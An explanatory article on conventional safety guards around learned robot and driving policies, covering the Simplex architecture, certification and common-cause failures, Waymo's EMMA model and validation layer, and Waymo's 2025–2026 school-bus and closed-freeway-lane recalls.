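# Conventional safety guards around learned robot and driving policies, and what they show about trust in the model

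## How a guard around a learned policy works

A policy is the program that turns a robot's or self-driving car's sensor readings into movement. Its output is usually a planned path for the next few seconds in a car, and a stream of commands to the joints and gripper in a robot arm. Programmers used to write policies by hand. Now the policy is often a large neural network trained on recorded examples, and nobody can tell from inspecting the network what it will do in a situation its examples did not cover. Companies that put such a network in charge of a heavy or fast machine usually add guards, which are components that can block, alter, limit or replace the network's output.

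### What a policy inherits

Robot recordings are scarce compared with web data, so most builders of robot policies start with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train this model, called the backbone, further on recordings of robots at work. The finished policy, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. *ScaleVLA* (2026) compares backbones with up to 552 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

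A policy built from a vision-language model, its backbone, takes the same inputs as that model, so it can carry over what the model learned from billions of captioned web images, as *Physical AI* (2026) explains. In many current designs, a smaller network called the action expert reads the backbone's internal representation of the scene and turns it into a short run of movements. Google researchers asked a robot arm running RT-2, the model that set the pattern for building policies this way, to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, a task that requires knowing who she is, which robot recordings do not teach. Inherited behaviour is the knowledge, judgement or habits that a policy gets from its backbone's pretraining rather than from its own robot or driving data.

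In *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the backbone's knowledge survives further training. They used emojis, which are common on the web but almost absent from robot recordings. A robot arm had to pick up a cube and put it on whichever of three emoji cards the instruction described. The researchers scored separately whether the cube landed on any card, a motor skill that only robot training can supply, and whether it landed on the right card, which requires recognition from the backbone. The backbone alone could identify 89% of the test emojis. After training on 913,000 robot recordings and then on 500 of the task itself, the policy handled the cube well but was poor at choosing the right card. When the team skipped the large round of robot training and trained the backbone directly on the task, recognition rose above 90%, but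 the arm took longer to learn to move.

That result comes from one task and one backbone, but *Mantis* (2025) describes the same erosion as common in VLAs. A builder cannot assume that the policy keeps the backbone's good judgement.

### Checkers, arbitrators, limiters and fallbacks

Guards differ in what they do to the policy's output.

| Guard | What it does | In a car | On a robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
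| Checker | Tests each proposed action or path and rejects or corrects those that break a rule | Throws out a path that runs through a parked van | Throws out a motion that would drive the elbow into the table |
| Arbitrator | Decides whether the policy or another controller is in command | Gives the steering to a hand-written planner when the car's predicted motion meets an obstacle | Takes the arm away from the policy when a person steps within reach |
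| Limiter | Caps a physical quantity | Holds the speed to 50 km/h whatever the policy requests | Caps the torque of each joint motor |
| Fallback | Takes over when another guard overrules the policy | Pulls in and stops at the roadside | Slows the arm and holds it still |

Most real systems combine several of these, and an arbitrator is useless without a fallback. The fallback is meant to bring the machine to a safe state, where it can remain without doing harm. For a car, that usually means standing still, out of traffic. A machine that cannot stop needs a different safe state, so an aeroplane's fallback may be to circle in clear air.

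*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shielding, which rejects or changes single actions but leaves the policy in control, from switching, which takes control away from the policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) mathematically defines a form of shielding in which the guard receives the policy's command and outputs the closest command that keeps the machine safe, which is usually the same command.

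### The Simplex architecture

The classic plan for fitting these parts together is Simplex, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It addresses how to use a program that performs well but that nobody can prove correct.

Sha illustrates this kind of guard with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A slow sorting routine has been formally proved correct, and a fast one has not. The fast routine runs in a compartment where it can reorder the items but cannot add, drop or change any. The guard checks the output in a single pass through the list and uses the slow routine instead if the output is wrong or late. The list always comes out sorted, usually quickly, and the proof of this does not depend on how the fast routine works.

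Steering a machine is harder because often no one can say whether a given command is correct. Sha therefore allows a clumsy or odd command, as long as it leaves the machine in a state from which a simple controller can still recover.

1. Engineers write down the admissible states: no collision, engine below its maximum speed, and so on.
2. They build a simple controller that they can verify, and work out from which states it can keep the machine admissible from then on. This set is the recovery region.
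3. The unverified high-performance controller runs the machine.
4. A monitor checks, many times a second, whether the machine is about to leave the recovery region.
5. If it is, the decision logic hands command to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

The recovery region is smaller than the set of admissible states, and the guard's design depends on this difference. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it is outside the recovery region because no controller can prevent a crash.

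A car at speed *v* that can brake at rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), braking at 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres, so the guard must start braking at least 25 metres from an obstacle. In practice it must act earlier, because the car keeps moving between the monitor's checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second, and the policy might be accelerating at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the guard has to take over from the policy at about 28 metres. Mobileye's distance rule for cars extends the same reasoning to traffic in which other vehicles are also moving.

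A formula can rarely describe the safe region for more complicated machines, so the guard has to predict the machine's motion instead. In the car experiments of *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the guard computes the set of positions the car could reach and switches to a collision-avoiding controller if that set touches an obstacle or the predicted positions of another vehicle. Such predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

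In the traditional scheme, the simple controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). This is more of a problem on a motorway than in a laboratory. A guard that returns control as soon as the danger passes may switch back and forth between the two controllers, so designers often add a condition that must be met before control is returned.

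Sha requires designers to prove that faults in the unverified part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault they have assumed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, relax part of this requirement. They prove that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the backup controller, so even the backup can be a neural network rather than a classical controller.

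Sha had neural networks in mind. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the 2001 article, lists them among the hard-to-verify techniques that belong on the high-performance side. But the idea was in use well before anyone put a learned policy in a car. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The first is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the second can handle.

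Guards are also used with human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, an automatic system, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In Hobbs and colleagues' terms, the pilot was the unverified controller and Auto GCAS was the guard. Using this guard does not imply that Air Force pilots fly badly.

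The requirements for Auto GCAS, in order of precedence, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. This order makes sense because pilots may switch off a system that interferes. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. The problem is milder for robots and cars, but a machine that keeps stopping unnecessarily is not much use. Designers therefore have a reason to keep a guard's list of prohibitions short, so a short list is only weak evidence that they trust everything left off it.

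### Why certification favours a guard

Functional safety is the engineering discipline of keeping control system malfunctions from causing harm. Its general standard is IEC 61508, while ISO 26262 covers cars and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Broadly, these standards require a manufacturer to identify the hazards, specify what the safety system must do about each, and show how dependably it will do it. IEC (2005) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade and an interlock that prevents it from running while the cover is open. Stopping the blade is the safety function, and the probability that the interlock works when needed is its safety integrity. For hardware, the evidence is largely failure rates. Software does not wear out, so its evidence is disciplined development from a written specification, with tests that trace back to each requirement.

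A large neural network has no such specification, because its behaviour comes from data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered reissue of an ISO/IEC technical report, lists this among the obstacles to verification, along with limited test coverage and the difficulty of separating one behaviour of the system from another. It adds that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. For cars, ISO 26262 covers faults, but a network that runs exactly as built and misreads a scene has no fault in that sense. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from such errors, but according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 does address them.

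Under the technical report, existing methods still apply when the AI is not part of the safety function and is separated enough that it cannot affect that function. Simplex offers a way to meet these conditions, with the manufacturer certifying the guard and leaving the policy uncertified. Zheng and colleagues, who consider full verification of general-purpose models "technically remote", recommend Simplex for systems built on them largely for this reason. The policy provides capability, and the guard controls how much authority the policy has at any moment.

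The separation is never quite complete, though. If a policy errs twice as often, its guard must step in twice as often, and the technical report classes AI that changes this demand rate as having an indirect effect on safety. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guard adds to confidence in the main controller but cannot replace that confidence.

### When policy and guard fail together

Suppose a policy makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and its guard misses one such error in 100. If the guard's misses are unrelated to the causes of the policy's errors, the rates multiply, and a dangerous error gets through once in a million hours. Showing that a policy alone is that safe would take an enormous amount of testing.

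Now suppose that 10% of the policy's errors have a cause that also blinds the guard, such as low sun shining into a camera they both use. In a million hours the policy makes 100 dangerous errors. The guard misses all ten that share a cause with its own failure. It misses one in 100 of the other 90, or 0.9 on average. In total, 10.9 errors get past the guard instead of 1, about eleven times as many.

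A better guard of the same kind hardly helps. Even if it missed only one in 1,000 of the ordinary errors, 10.1 errors would still get through, because nearly all of those come from the shared cause. Even a shared fraction of 1% doubles the original rate.

IEC (2010) provides a method for estimating the effect of such common causes in hardware. This has been harder for software. According to Foo's slides, Sha held in 2001 that no method could ensure that different versions of a program would have independent faults, or reliably quantify the effect of correlated ones. This is a strong argument for a guard that differs in kind from the policy, with its own sensors and computer, and with explicit geometry instead of learned perception. It is also an argument against using one backbone for both, since two networks with the same pretraining may well misread the same strange scene.

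A hand-written checker around a neural network sometimes reflects distrust of the model. It may also be there because a certifier needs something to certify, or because, as with the F-16 pilots, even a very good controller occasionally fails. Much depends on what the guard tests. A simple program can measure distance, speed and force, but it can't tell whether a bottle holds bleach or whether its contents belong in a drink. Those are questions of semantic safety, the avoidance of harm that depends on what things mean. A policy that can answer them probably owes much of that ability to its backbone. If a guard does reflect distrust, it may be distrust of the movements the policy learned from robot and driving data, or of the judgement it inherited from the backbone.

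## Waymo's validation layer and the role of its Gemini-trained model

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has used Google's Gemini model in two ways. In the research project EMMA, a version of Gemini predicted the car's whole path from camera images. In the cars that carry passengers, a Gemini-trained model interprets unusual scenes, another network generates the path, and a validation layer checks the path before the car follows it.

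### EMMA, a research model that wrote its path as text

In October 2024, Waymo released EMMA, which it made by further training Gemini 1.0 Nano-1, a small Gemini model, on recorded driving (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The network receives images from cameras around the car, a routing instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions as numbers written in text. It outputs the car's future positions in the same form. In one example, it predicts the next five seconds for a car moving at about 4 metres per second, as 25 pairs of numbers. The first pair, "0.83, 0.01", puts the car 83 centimetres further on and 1 centimetre to the side. Other software would turn the positions into steering and acceleration.

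Hwang and colleagues wrote positions as plain text because Gemini already handled it and they wanted every task to draw on as much of the pretraining as possible. Special symbols would have made the answers shorter. Training the path planner needs no human labels, since the recording shows where the car went next.

The team also measured how much the pretraining helped. On nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 driving scenes, the model predicted three seconds of driving from the previous two. Its predicted positions were on average 0.32 metres from the real ones when it started from Gemini's weights, and 0.37 metres when the same network started from random weights. Five centimetres is a modest gain, and nuScenes is an easy test. Hwang and colleagues concede that extending the car's past motion solves many of its scenes. But an average over ordinary driving gives little weight to the rare events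 where knowledge from the web ought to matter most.

The evidence on rare events is mostly pictures. EMMA's predicted path slowed for a squirrel, though nobody had trained the model to detect squirrels, and changed lanes to avoid a ladder on a freeway. Hwang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate what the model can do, so they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed. One test compared EMMA with people, who looked at pictures of roads and judged whether the lane ahead was temporarily blocked. A version of EMMA trained only for this task scored higher than people when "unsure" counted as a wrong answer, but lower once the researchers dropped the pictures that people were unsure about.

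On a Waymo benchmark with a five-second horizon, EMMA's error was 0.68 metres, compared with 0.63 metres for Wayformer, a specialised motion predictor. Training on Waymo's internal collection of 24 million driving scenarios reduced EMMA's error to 0.61 metres, and chain-of-thought reasoning reduced it further to 0.54 metres.

Chain-of-thought means that the model writes out an explanation along with its answer. In its explanation, EMMA describes the scene, lists the important objects with their positions, describes what those objects are doing, and picks one of 12 driving decisions, such as "Keep speed, then brake." On Waymo's internal data, this improved planning by 6.7%. The driving decision alone improved it by 3.0% and the list of objects by 1.5%, while the description of the scene made no difference.

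Hwang and colleagues also found that, once training had converged, it made little difference whether the explanation came before or after the path. A car that must act quickly could therefore generate the path first and skip the explanation. The finding also makes the explanation poor evidence of how the model chose the path, because a path generated first cannot depend on the text that follows it.

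When Waymo announced EMMA, it listed the obstacles to using the model as a standalone driver. EMMA processes at most four frames at a time, so it has almost no memory of how a scene developed. It doesn't use radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It is also slow. A variant that Hwang and colleagues tuned for speed, partly by removing the written reasoning, produces three outputs a second, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers nearly 7 metres between outputs.

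The fourth obstacle, verification, matters most for a guard. EMMA can plan a path directly from images without first producing a list of objects. It can produce such a list on request, but Hwang and colleagues warn that the list is not guaranteed to agree with the path. A checker that compared the two might be testing the path against objects that did not influence it. All the planning results come from recorded driving, in which EMMA's planned paths could not affect what happened next.

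Waymo presented EMMA as research from the start. Teslarati's *Waymo launches its AI research model for self-driving operations* reported at the time that the company was not using it in operational vehicles. Waymo's two later accounts of its deployed driver, from December 2025 and August 2026, describe a different architecture and do not mention EMMA. That architecture has a Gemini-trained component that may draw on EMMA, but Waymo does not claim a connection.

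### From the sensors to the wheels

Waymo's December account, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes the Waymo Foundation Model, a large model that underlies the driver and the systems that simulate and grade its driving. Waymo's example of an extremely rare scene, a vehicle on fire on the road ahead, helps trace a decision through the model.

A network called the sensor fusion encoder first combines readings from the car's cameras, lidar and radar over time. It outputs explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. It also outputs embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that encode what it has extracted in a form only other networks can use. The encoder might well represent the burning vehicle as an obstacle with a clear lane beside it.

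A second network, the driving VLM, is a vision-language model that processes the camera images. Waymo trained it "using Gemini" and fine-tuned it on its own driving data. It is unclear from Waymo's wording whether Gemini is the backbone or helped to train a different one, though the company says the VLM has Gemini's world knowledge. The VLM can recognise that the vehicle is burning and that driving past it is a bad idea even though there is room. It then sends a semantic signal that prompts the driver to take another route or turn around.

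The signal affects the car's path only indirectly. Both networks feed a third, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path, along with signals for checking that path. Waymo's August post calls the VLM's contributions "hints", which may understate the connection. An architecture slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows embeddings from the VLM as well as semantics, rationales and text. If the decoder receives all of these, the VLM could affect how it processes the whole scene, and a warning about fire would be only the easiest part of that influence to read. Waymo has not published how much weight the decoder gives to the VLM.

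The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses it as a teacher to train a smaller student network to reproduce its behaviour, a process called distillation. The student has the same general structure and makes every driving decision on board, within milliseconds, according to Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026). The validation layer checks the student's proposed path before the car follows it.

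Any knowledge of fire that the driver inherited from Gemini has thus been through at least two further rounds of training. Such training can erode inherited knowledge, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' emoji experiment. Waymo's driver may have avoided this loss, since the company trains the VLM on driving scenes where meaning matters and writes that distillation preserves the large models' performance. But Waymo gives no figures for rare scenes, where a loss would be hardest to notice.

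Passengers may also use Gemini as a voice assistant in the cabin, but this is a separate product. It can change the music or pass on a request to pull over. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* that it cannot control the car's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data.

### What the validation layer checks

The fullest public description of the layer is a few sentences in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), by Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software. The layer checks every path the driver proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws, and steps in if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

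Waymo describes the layer as a "hard backstop" and as "AI-based". It says the layer uses techniques like reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards and penalties, and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". The layer therefore differs from the Simplex architecture, which relies on a simple, verifiable program.

The two descriptions can both be true if "hard" describes the guard's rules but not the information it applies them to. Suppose a rule says the car must keep out of any space a cyclist will occupy in the next two seconds. A program can check this with plain geometry and enforce it without exception, but it needs a prediction of where the cyclist will be, which in a modern car almost certainly comes from a neural network. The traffic rule "Do not enter on red" is also strict, but something has to decide which light governs the car's lane and what colour it is.

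On another reading, a network judges directly whether a path is acceptable, and the driver cannot overrule its veto, but the network's judgement would be as difficult to verify as the driver's own. Waymo's brief description fits either reading, or a mixture of both.

Some learning in the guard can help it avoid unnecessary braking. A checker that treated every lidar return as a solid obstacle would presumably brake for steam and drifting plastic bags, and a robotaxi that stops without cause in fast traffic creates a danger. A learned checker can better distinguish harmless objects from real obstacles, but engineers must rely on testing it, as they do for the driver.

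Waymo does not list dangers like the burning vehicle among the things its validation layer checks. If the VLM missed the fire, a path past it in a clear lane would still be physically possible, free of collisions and probably legal, so a layer that tested only those things would approve it. The generative reasoning that Waymo mentions might allow the layer to catch this mistake. If the VLM detected a fire that was not there, the layer would check that the detour was legal and free of collisions, and the passenger would lose a few minutes.

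### How independent the layer is

Waymo calls the validation layer both "separate" and "independent", but also says that the world decoder, which generates the path, generates signals for validating it. Waymo presents this as an advantage. The foundation model produces explicit objects and road elements as well as embeddings, so a path can be tested against those objects and road elements while the car is driving. EMMA had no dependable equivalent of these explicit outputs.

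How much protection this gives depends on the mistake. Suppose the model has correctly listed a cyclist, but the path it generates clips the cyclist's rear wheel. A checker can easily catch the conflict between the path and the list, even if both came from the same network. Now suppose the sensor fusion encoder has missed the cyclist altogether. The path runs through space that the list also shows as empty, so a checker that relies on the list approves it. This is the shared cause that removed most of the guard's benefit in the previous section's calculation.

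Waymo's use of different kinds of sensors makes some shared failures less likely. Low sun can dazzle a camera but not radar, and lidar supplies its own light. This variety helps less when every sensor registers an object but the network that combines their readings misidentifies it or wrongly predicts where it is going.

The layer may have its own perception, working directly from the raw lidar and radar data, with the decoder's signals as an extra. That would justify the word "independent" much better, but Waymo does not say whether the layer works this way. The duplicate hardware doesn't answer the question either. Waymo describes its onboard computer as two engines that normally work as one, either of which can take over if the other has a fault. This protects against a failed chip, but not against a scene that the networks misread if both engines run the same ones.

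Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to find bad driving in simulation and in recorded trips. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic, the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the driver, the Critic and the simulator all derive from the same foundation model. The Critic has a different task and different training, and it can review a drive once the outcome is known, but it could still inherit a blind spot that the driver also has. Waymo also uses human experts and other evaluation methods before it releases a new version, which should help catch any shared blind spots.

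Much that would settle these questions is not public:

- how often the layer rejects a path, and how often it is right to;
- what happens after a rejection, whether the driver must propose another path, the layer corrects the old one, or a fallback takes over;
- which parts of the layer are learned, and from what data;
- how the same driver performs in tests with the layer switched off.

On the second point, Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-made summary of a talk, mentions "tiered fallback architectures" but gives no detail.

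Of these, the rejection rate would best show how far Waymo trusts its driver. Waymo's crash statistics cannot replace it because they describe the whole car, including the guard. A driver that almost never errs and rarely needs its guard could have the same crash record as an erratic driver whose guard corrects it several times a day.

### Why the VLM does not drive

Waymo gives two reasons for not leaving the driving to a model of this kind, and they have different consequences. The first is specific to vision-language models, which Waymo finds too slow for real-time control and says lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. EMMA's results support this. EMMA is slow, and Hwang and colleagues show one case in which it missed a distant oncoming vehicle for one frame while planning to edge left, and another in which its path left too little room for a motorbike.

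These are engineering limits that may not last. Waymo has increased its onboard computing power twentyfold in eight years, and Hwang and colleagues suggest ways to add lidar to models like EMMA. If speed and spatial skill were the only problems, a faster VLM with better sensors could eventually take over planning.

The second reason would still apply to it. Thirumalai told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that even the best models, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate, meaning they produce confident output with no basis in fact. A chatbot user can ask again after a bad answer, but once a car has acted on one, the consequences can't be undone. This argument covers every large network in the vehicle, including the world decoder. It therefore supports checking the path whichever network proposes it, and only incidentally supports keeping the VLM away from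 the controls.

Vanhoucke, another Waymo engineer, warns in *Foundation models For autonomous driving* that models trained to copy expert drivers may be optimising an incomplete or wrong objective, which can lead to undesirable or unsafe behaviour. The slides show a traffic simulation model that came too close to pedestrians and to the vehicle in front, and behaved better after further training on preferences between possible movements. The model learned these faults from imitating drivers, without any web pretraining.

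Waymo nonetheless writes that such models "excel at high-level reasoning", and it wants their help in situations far outside the driver's normal training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at the scene of a collision. Waymo has the fewest recordings of these situations to check the VLM's reading against. The company appears to trust inherited knowledge enough to use it where it is hardest to verify, though only as one input among several. The VLM could still hallucinate there. If it took an officer's "stop" for "go", the resulting path might be free of obstacles, and stopping it would depend on the validation layer being able to read the gesture for itself.

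Thirumalai also told Axios, more broadly, that Waymo had found pure end-to-end systems too unsafe for a service as large as its own. In such a system, a single network turns raw sensor data into driving commands. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made a similar point in an interview with Cheeky Pint. According to *lessons from dmitri dolgov*, a digest of his remarks, a basic end-to-end system can drive well in ordinary cases but in rare ones falls far short of what driverless operation requires.

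Thirumalai's claim is about "pure" end-to-end systems, not learned driving in general. Most of the driving in a Waymo car is learned, and Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end, meaning that corrections from the final output flow back through all the parts. Unlike a pure system, Waymo's produces explicit objects and road elements along the way, and a separate layer checks the result.

Waymo also has a commercial interest in the claim. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt would favour the company because of its long head start in testing and data. It describes the argument as a jab at Tesla, which relies on cameras and an end-to-end network. Axios thinks Waymo's experience gives its view weight but does not settle the debate. Waymo has tried the approach it rejects and has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver,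 so its judgement deserves to be taken seriously. But it has not published the safety bar or the results of the systems that missed it, so outsiders cannot tell whether those systems fell short by a factor of two or a thousand.

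## Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone failures

In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. They hit nobody. Waymo recalled its cars over both problems, which meant reporting a safety defect to the regulator and changing the software, but both kinds of violation continued afterwards.

### Passing stopped school buses

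When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on the driver's side. Other drivers must then stop and stay stopped. In Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator drove around a stopped bus, near children who were getting off, and then down the bus's left side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

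On 24 November 2025, the regulator emailed Waymo about 19 violations documented by Austin's school district and asked whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In one case, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

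Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then moved off too early. Waymo's software has features that keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus and moved it forward to clear the way.

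The features for making way existed before the fault and became dangerous only when the predictions they relied on changed. A guard whose rules depend on a network's predictions has the same weakness, because an update to the network can change what the guard does even if nobody changes its rules.

Waymo corrected the software so that making way for another vehicle no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. It installed the update on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. Waymo knew of 12 police citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

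At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the event from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car stopped for the bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, the staff who advise Waymo's cars from a distance. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

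This looks like a different fault from the one Waymo had fixed, because the car waited for an answer and a human agent gave it the wrong one. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the agent's mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, so the human drivers there are a low standard for comparison.

Austin's count of violations had reached 23 by late January, and the district told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal reported that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The fix may have corrected the August fault but left other ways for a car to pass a bus. The regulator has not yet determined the causes.

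Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is some evidence of improvement, but citations undercount violations. In the earliest known case of the August fault, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then kept going. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation.

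### Entering closed freeway lanes

The first freeway incidents were in Phoenix, where Waymo cars failed six times in April 2026 to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June.

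In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives the cause as wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. In the first case, the car recognises the closure but enters it to avoid another hazard, which is an error of priorities like that of the cars at the school buses. The second is a perception error, such as not recognising a row of cones as a closure. Waymo does not say how many of the May incidents were of each kind.

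The June update, for 3,871 cars, addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected it might be in one, which reduces the danger even when the software is unsure. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote staff help more when a car entered one. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

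*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The three cars on 9 November entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, a Waymo on Interstate 280 briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

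California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban stands until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. Waymo stressed that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets. Before the pause, it offered freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

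On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed them to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy. At the end of November, Rivers reported that the only measure in place was keeping the cars off freeways.

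The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. If the car moved because it could no longer detect the officer, it had interpreted the gesture correctly but stopped following it too soon. A human driver would normally assume that "stop" still applied if a passing van briefly hid the officer.

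Keeping the cars off freeways is a crude guard, but it works without requiring the car to interpret its surroundings. A map shows which roads are freeways, and a simple program can reject any route that uses them. The same method works for planned construction once someone has marked the closure on the map, because a program can then keep the car from crossing the closure's edge. It does not work for unmapped closures or for police traffic breaks, which move along the road.

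### Paths that are clear but wrong

A path past a stop arm or a row of cones can be free of collisions and still be wrong because of what the arm or cones mean, as with the open lane beside the burning vehicle. In its school-bus recall report, Waymo notes that the sensors used to detect and avoid people remained "fully functional" while its cars drove past the buses.

The law requires drivers to do more than avoid collisions because they can't always stop in time. A car passing a bus at 11 metres per second (40 km/h) and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 7.6 metres to stop, and a child can step out from behind the bus closer than that. The car's sensors can't detect the child beforehand if the bus is in the way. The stop arm means drivers don't have to judge whether anyone is about to appear.

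A guard can enforce this only if some part of the system has perceived the stop arm and someone has written a rule for what it means. The school-bus recall suggests that even that may not be enough. The cars had stopped for the buses, so the software had presumably registered what the signals required, but it then gave priority to making way for the bus. Engineers also have to ensure that such a rule takes priority over conflicting rules, and they have to foresee those conflicts or find them in testing.

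Waymo says its validation layer checks paths against traffic laws, and passing a stopped school bus is illegal. But neither the December 2025 nor the June 2026 recall report mentions the layer, so the public cannot tell whether it had a school-bus rule at the time, approved the paths, or rejected them and was overridden. The reports also don't mention the Gemini-trained model, although Waymo wants to use it for unusual scenes. The incidents therefore are not evidence for or against the knowledge the driver gained from Gemini. They do show that the system as a whole, with any help from that model and the validation layer, sometimes misinterpreted a scene or failed to act on a correct interpretation.

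### What the crash record measures

Waymo's crash record is strong. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). This is compatible with the failures above, because illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone is not counted as a crash.

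The 82% figure covers the whole car, so it also cannot show how much the guard contributes. Suppose comparable human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had 180. Without the guard, the learned driver might have had 200 injury crashes or 5,000, so the guard might have prevented 20 or 4,820. The published reduction would be 82% in both cases. Remote staff and Waymo's choice of where to drive also affect the crash count. Taking the cars off freeways will affect later figures too, without changing how well the learned driver handles a closed lane.

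The comparison depends on how closely the human drivers' conditions match Waymo's. If the humans did more of their driving on dangerous roads or in bad weather, part of the 82% would come from those conditions. Waymo did the analysis, so it also chose the benchmark. A total for all roads can hide a weakness on one kind, such as freeways under construction. Deaths are also too rare for the comparison to measure well. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average human driving would result in only about three deaths.

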